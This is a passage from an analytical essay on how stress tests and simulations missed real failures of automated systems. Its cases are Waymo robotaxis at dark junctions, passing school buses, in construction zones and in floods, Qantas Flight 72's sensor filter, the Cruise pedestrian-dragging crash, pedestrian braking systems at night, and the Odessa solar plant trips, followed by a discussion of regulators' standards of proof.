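In the worked example, cutting the share of encounters that prompt a request from 50% to 10% removes the queue. It also removes a safety check, and Waymo has not published how often an assistant stopped a car from making a mistake. According to KQED, Waymo said that the 7,000 crossings went "without incident", which by the 3/n rule would put the chance of an incident below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing. But the crossings all came from one outage, and a human approved an unknown number of them, so the figure doesn't apply to cars that cross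 without asking.

Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had anticipated roughly the right failure when they called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal to require companies to join simulations of different emergencies. These simulations could include the remote staff, the hotline and the depots, which a test of the car leaves out. They should probably cover ordinary crowds as well as disasters. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

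### False readings 1.2 seconds apart

The cars' own sensors were apparently working on the evening of the blackout. On Qantas Flight 72, one sensor unit's readings conflicted with those of two others, and the aircraft's computers had a filter for that kind of conflict.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the computers' filter for sensor data failed.

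The computers need the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, and the remedy is to push the nose down. Three units each supplied a value, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers used an earlier, stored value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the average. After that, according to FlightGlobal, they treated a further false reading as valid data.

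| Time since the first false reading | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored) |
| 0.5 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

(The angles are invented, and the real computers also limited how fast the average could change.) With these readings, the computers act as if the aircraft were about to stall.

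According to an ATSB text quoted in *AF447*, a post on a pilots' forum, the filter failed only when the first false reading lasted less than a second and a second one was present 1.2 seconds after the computers detected the first. The designers had considered bad data, and the filter coped with single false readings, values that drifted steadily away from the true one, and most series of false readings.

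Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the gap. The sensor unit's maker had not identified this kind of failure in its own safety analysis, and the ATSB concluded that Airbus's processes did not fully account for frequent false readings from one unit. In fault-injection terms, the assumed fault distribution covered the right sensor and roughly the right kind of error, but not the right timing.

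No number of tests with a single false reading could have exposed the gap. Tests with two could, depending on how the testers chose the interval. Suppose each false reading lasts 0.2 seconds and the second starts at a random moment in the ten seconds after the first. Only a start between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds defeats the filter, which is a 2% chance per test, and it takes about 150 tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the testers instead increase the interval by a tenth of a second each time, they are certain to find it within about 100 tests, and will probably hit it after a dozen. (The 0.2 seconds is invented.)

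By contrast, waiting for the fault to appear in service would not have been a practical way to find it. It caused one such event in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would average more than three years between events. The ATSB found that this was rare enough to meet the certification requirement for a "hazardous" failure, so the aircraft met its reliability target even though every copy had the same systematic fault. An inexpensive laboratory test could have found that fault if someone had thought to run it.

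The sensor unit had a different kind of fault, in which its processor was probably labelling the values of other quantities as angle of attack. Investigators never found the trigger. The same unit had failed this way two years earlier, and a unit in another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008, without an upset either time. These three cases are the only ones known in more than 128 million operating hours across all units of that model. The unit worked normally after a restart, so a technician testing it on the ground would have found nothing wrong.

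The unit marked its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid and raised a fault message, but it sent the false angles of attack marked as valid. Its built-in tests covered almost all potential problems, but nobody had designed one for this failure. Fault injection that replaces a sensor's whole output with an error flag would also have missed it, because that method doesn't produce false data marked as valid.

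In the table above, the median of the three values stays at 2° throughout, but Airbus kept the average of the first two units in its redesign. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added further checks that the values are consistent.

The flight control computers were conventional, so engineers could read the rule, find the 1.2-second interval and remove it. A learned controller that receives the last few seconds of readings could have a similar weakness at a particular interval, but nobody could look up that interval in the code. Testers would have to search for it, as the adaptive methods do, and include false readings that come and go.

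### A collision that the software misread

In the third case, the software misinterpreted sensor readings that were mostly correct. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the incident. The published result was a 109-page legal report with an 86-page technical analysis, partly redacted (Koopman, 2024). Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the collision (Axios, 2024). It also judged that the car could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management,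 2024). The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before the impact.

The errors came afterwards:

| Source of information | What the software concluded | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | No pedestrian located | She had fallen, and only her legs were in view |
| Impact | A side collision | A frontal impact |
| Position | Not yet in the lane next to the kerb | Already in that lane |
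| Wheel speeds | A failed wheel-speed sensor | The pedestrian was under the car |

After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop where it was or pull over. The software classified the impact as a side collision, so its response was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives the car's speed during this manoeuvre as 7.7 miles per hour. The car was already beside the kerb, so it would not have had to change lanes.

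The wheel speeds are the clearest case of conflicting signals. According to a passage from the Quinn Emanuel report quoted in The Autopian, the car could have moved as much as 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because it detected an imbalance among its wheels, which a diagnostic program attributed to a failed sensor. But the sensor reading was accurate, because the person beneath the car was making the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. Without the mistaken diagnosis, the car could have dragged her up to 80 feet further.

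A routine fault-injection test would probably not have exposed this problem. If a tester feeds the car a false wheel speed, the car flags a broken sensor and stops, and the tester records a pass. Exposing the problem requires a scenario in which the sensor is right and something is under the car. The designers in effect assumed that if one wheel's speed reading differs from the other three, its sensor is faulty. That is usually true in normal driving but much less likely just after a collision.

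The other assumption that failed was that the software could identify the type of collision, which determined whether the car should stop or pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, as the blackout later showed. Cruise's car would have passed a test that required it to pull over after a collision, and Waymo's cars at the dark junctions would have passed one that required them to stop and wait for help. In both cases, the right fallback depended on information that the car had wrong or lacked, such as whether someone was under it or how long the queue for assistance was.

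A stress scenario could have covered this accident without including the other driver. "A person is under the car after an impact" could follow from many kinds of accident, and a team that worked backwards from the injury, as in a fault tree, could have arrived at it without imagining this chain of events, which was so unusual that a tester might never have listed it. *The Autopian* remarks that any human driver who had just hit someone would be aware of dragging them. Human drivers do not always notice, but the remark describes the check that the car lacked.

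Remote assistance could hardly have prevented the dragging, which probably lasted only a few seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not determine what the remote assistants saw.

### Reports exist only where something failed

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often stress tests miss dangerous scenarios, because problems that developers find and fix before release do not lead to accident reports. Suppose a test programme exposes 16 of the 20 dangerous scenarios that a machine will meet, and the developers fix all 16 before release. The remaining four cause accidents, and investigators write four reports. Testing caught 80% of the dangerous scenarios, but it missed every one described in the reports. The reports would look the same if testing had caught none of the 16 and those scenarios had not come up yet.

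Case reports also often omit near misses and successes. Two of the three known failures of the Qantas sensor unit caused no upset, and they are on record mainly because the third injured people. Waymo had a reason to publish its count of 7,000 crossings after the blackout, but no comparable count exists for the smaller outages in which the checks worked. Without such counts, case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

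Operators don't readily share their records, even with a regulator. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). It released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the city's hearing in March, it would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car in operation. Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise is more detailed, but Stanford CIS points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the report contains almost nothing about General Motors' role.

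The ATSB is independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and its full report has separate chapters on the requirements, the development of the flight control system and the design of the filter. Readers can learn from it that Airbus tested the system and roughly what the tests left out. Neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing mentions whether the company had ever simulated a city-wide outage, so readers cannot tell whether a stress test wrongly predicted what happened on 20 December or nobody had run one.

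## Field records set against earlier tests and repairs

When a company repairs a fault and returns its machines to service, it is predicting that the failure will stop. Outsiders can check that prediction even if the company never publishes its tests. Waymo has made three such repairs since November 2025, for failures involving school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads, and similar failures followed each one.

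### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo taxis in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the cause. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

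| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation that Waymo attributes to the August release |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the repair and tells the Austin school district that updates are in place |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the repair |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November |
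| 1 December | A Waymo passes a bus that has been flashing for nearly a minute |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations |
| 6 November 2026 | The regulator opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

The December recall only formally recorded the repair that Waymo had finished installing in November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

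The five violations that the school district reported in its letter of 20 November (Austin ISD, 2025) are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The later violations are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* describes one on 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, five more than in November.

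The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week. If schools were closed for three of the eight weeks after its letter, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations in the other five. At that rate, chance would still produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so these numbers are equally consistent with a useless repair and a fairly good one.

A year later, the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The period after the repair was probably also much longer, so the repair may still have prevented many violations. If the regulator's count covered two school months before the repair and eight after it, a repair that prevented 70% of violations would still leave 55% of the total in the later period.

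### What the tests may have left out

The recall filing's only description of testing is that Waymo deployed the repair "following successful validation". It doesn't give the scenarios, number of runs or pass criterion, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests produced a wrong result or left out the conditions in which the cars later failed.

One publicly reported test took place in early December, when the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo ran two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. If the cars had made 60 approaches (an invented figure) and handled all of them correctly, the 3/n rule would put the chance of a violation below about 5% per approach, a bound far too loose to show that violations are rare.

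The violation on 12 January suggests another gap. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was loading children. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

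A test of the car alone would probably have recorded a pass here, since the car stopped and requested assistance. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the board has not yet determined a probable cause. The assistant's wrong answer contributed, but so did the car's uncertainty about a flashing bus in clear daylight and its software's acceptance of the answer. The repair dealt with cars that wrongly classify themselves as being in the way, which was not obviously the problem that morning.

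There may be other causes. Hafezizadeh said some Waymos didn't stop for buses at all, whereas the recall describes cars that stop or start to stop and then proceed. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release can't have come from the fault Waymo identified.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

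Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Another of its recall filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

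Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Public rides returned in late July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo made its prediction explicit this time, and Gizmodo quotes it as resuming freeway service "including areas with construction".

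On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

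Waymo did not mention validation in either version of the filing. It gave only a general outline of the repair in the first, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and explained what had changed in the second, of 2 July.

The second version helps explain the incident on Interstate 280. Waymo wrote that the cars now respond better to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. But Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the police there had stopped traffic to clear debris, so that part of the repair may never have been triggered.

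The filing and the California order describe 16 cars in closed lanes, but on only four dates. Cars with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so the 16 cars may represent as few as four independent events. Because there may be so few independent events, the four months between the return to freeways and the Burlingame incident are not good evidence that the repair worked for a while. The filing also lists no incursion in the first five months of freeway rides, when the cars did not have the repair.

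### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. The car detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek (AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026)). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive, but did not change the driving software.

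That remedy works only if the warning comes before the flooding. In Atlanta a month later, streets flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the newspaper's journalists was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The company didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods that come with no weather warning, such as those caused by a burst water main.

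Waymo returned to San Antonio in September with software that was supposed to detect floodwater better (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The San Antonio car would have passed a test that only required it to detect floodwater, so the test has to require the car to stay out of the water.

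### Why a recurrence is not a failure rate

A single recurrence refutes the claim that a failure will never happen again. But calculating a failure rate from a recurrence, as from an accident report, also requires a count of the times the cars handled the situation correctly.

For school buses, the nearest thing to such a count is a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Suppose there are 3,000 a week, and a car without the repair commits a violation in one of every 500. That makes six violations a week. A repair that prevents 90% of them would be a considerable success, yet there would still be a new violation every 12 days. (All these figures are invented apart from the "thousands".)

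Dividing Austin's violations by Waymo's encounters would not give the real rate, because the violations come from one city's bus cameras and the encounters from the whole country. It is also unclear what Waymo counts as an encounter. The regulator has the incident totals but marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same post quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

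The claim that the repaired cars are better than human drivers has the same problem. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about 200 per school week, nearly all by human drivers. Waymo's five violations in the five or so school weeks after the district's letter would be around 0.5% of the total. Waymos did better than the other drivers only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that met a stopped bus. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often its cars met stopped school buses in Austin.

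### The crash record and the replayed crashes

Crash rates are much better documented than violations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas. Most of the researchers were Waymo employees, and the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%.

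Waymo's more recent figures are similar. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An independent analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the fleet's crash rate per mile is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as Waymo added cars.

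In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. In the role of the driver who started the crash, the software avoided all 52 crashes. In the role of the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 and reduced the severity of four. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind, and the outcome didn't change.

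The replay suggested that the cars would have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the field record shows the same. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the replay concerned deaths and the field study mostly injuries, and the software had changed many times in between. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet could have none without being any safer than human drivers.

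The choice of crashes matters more. Human drivers had crashed in all 72 cases, often because they were speeding, had been drinking or ran a red light. Replaying these crashes shows whether a driverless car would repeat human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car makes, such as waiting at a dark signal for an answer from an overloaded assistant, or misclassifying itself as blocking a school bus it has stopped for.

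### A good average with a bad exception

These failures barely affect the crash record, partly because most of them are not crashes. When a Waymo passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the drive still counts as crash-free mileage. The peer-reviewed study also provides almost no evidence about freeway construction zones, because its data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

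Even if some of these failures did cause injuries, the average would hardly move. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.8, which is 80% fewer. Now add 16 cars in closed freeway lanes over 20 million miles, and assume that one such incursion in 50 injures someone. The fleet's rate rises to 0.816, and the reduction slips from 80% to 79.6%. (Only the 16 is real.)

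The incursions into those closures concentrate the risk on a few road workers, who get no benefit from safer junctions elsewhere. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents on Route 101, and it mentions no injuries from the earlier ones in its recall filing. But even if all 16 incursions were harmless and independent, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance of an injury per incursion would be about 17%. California's order is therefore compatible with the good average, which is a sound reason to think that the cars prevent injuries overall but does not justify letting them drive past road workers.

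### Automatic brakes in the dark

Driverless fleets are small, so automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is probably the best case for comparing track tests with a large number of crashes. These systems brake the car when its sensors detect someone in its path. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating them on a test track in 2019. In the tests, a dummy crossed the road or walked along its edge, always in daylight.

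In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS used nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes to compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking. Cars with the system hit 27% fewer pedestrians, so a benefit on the track did carry over to the road, but it was far from the complete avoidance that the best cars achieved in the tests. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit streets at night. Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

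The overall 27% reduction doesn't show the result on unlit roads, much as the Waymo average doesn't show the result in construction zones. If crashes fell by about a third where there was light and not at all where there wasn't, an average of 27% means that roughly four-fifths of them happened in the light. The dark roads therefore lower the average only slightly, even though about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen at night.

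The IIHS responded with a night test that used the same dummy on an unlit track, with the car's headlights on low beam and then on high beam. Of the first 23 models it tested in 2022, four earned the top rating, seven the next one, eight a basic rating and four no credit. The new test gave manufacturers a reason to improve how their systems performed in the dark, which the daylight test had never measured.

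The study compared cars that had the system with cars that didn't, so it doesn't show that cars with better ratings hit fewer people. Buyers of cars with such systems may also drive more carefully, although Cicchino adjusted for differences such as the driver's age. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers had enough crashes to find out which conditions a test had left out, and then added those conditions to the test. Doing so took several years and hundreds of thousands of cars on the road.

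### Solar plants that should have stayed connected

Power grids allow a different comparison, between the models engineers use to approve a plant and how the plant actually behaves. Before a solar plant connects to the grid, its owner gives the grid operator a simulation model of it. The operator uses the model to check, among other things, that the plant will keep running through a short circuit elsewhere on the network. Short circuits are routine, and protective equipment normally clears them in a fraction of a second.

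On 9 May 2021, a short circuit at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants across a wide area to cut their output by about 1,100 megawatts. The solar plants were undamaged and should have kept running through the disturbance. However, much of the protective software in their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, read the disturbance as dangerous and shut them down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated with its regional body in Texas. Their report, *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), found that the studies done to approve the plants had not revealed the problem. Some models left out the protection that had tripped, and others had settings that didn't match the equipment on site.

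Solar plants near the same city failed again on 4 June 2022. They lost about 1,700 megawatts, and the grid lost about 2,500 in total, including conventional generators. According to NERC's second report, several of the plants had also failed in 2021. One cause was a protection setting that reacts to a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, which a distant short circuit can easily produce. A plant model without that setting will keep running through the simulated short circuit, however often an engineer repeats the test.

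Inverter controls are conventional software, so the Odessa events aren't evidence of how neural networks behave. They are relevant to the simulators, because engineers would train and test a learned grid controller on the same sort of plant models. If the models leave out a protection setting, the controller learns to rely on solar plants that will disconnect when they are needed. Neither improving the controller nor testing it on more short circuits would help.

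The plants' failures were also far from independent. Many owners used inverters from the same few manufacturers, with similar factory settings, and one short circuit triggered all the failures. An approval study cannot reveal such simultaneous failures if it checks one new plant at a time and assumes that its neighbours stay connected, just as a one-car test cannot reveal a queue for remote assistance.

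Investigators could find the errors in the models because some plants had recorded the disturbance in enough detail. Where the recordings were too coarse, the cause often stayed unknown. In Order 901 (2023), the federal energy regulator has since directed NERC to write standards requiring owners to record disturbances and validate their models against the equipment's actual performance.

### What regulators accept as proof

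The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence only if they show that the simulation is credible. They must state what the simulator is for and where it stops being valid, document the data behind it, estimate its uncertainty, and compare its results with physical tests. The approval authority can run its own tests to check the comparison.

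The United Nations has been preparing a similar global regulation on automated driving. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and to show that their simulation tools are credible. Assessors run track and road tests, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report problems. If authorities collect those reports alongside the original test results, they can compare the two directly.

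The value of the credibility check depends on which scenarios the manufacturer repeats physically. The three simulators that Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco compared gave the same results on ordinary roads, but their results often differed on difficult ones. A manufacturer could therefore honestly validate a simulator on routine driving and learn little about how well it simulates a closed lane. Assessors would do better to pick cases near the border between passing and failing, as Fremont and colleagues did with some of their pedestrian tests.

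The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a company can report a repair to the regulator with two words about validation, or none, as happened in the Waymo recalls. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that, according to Freedom Bunker, let the DMV place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let the police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. Those powers apply once something has gone wrong on the road, and don't depend on whether a simulation was accurate.

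The freeway order is currently the strictest demand for proof in California. CBS News reports that the restrictions will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department's public statement doesn't specify how much evidence is needed or whether simulation counts. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 consecutive closures without an incursion. If Waymo's test drivers passed 20 different closures a day (an invented figure), this would take five months, and the software couldn't change during that time.
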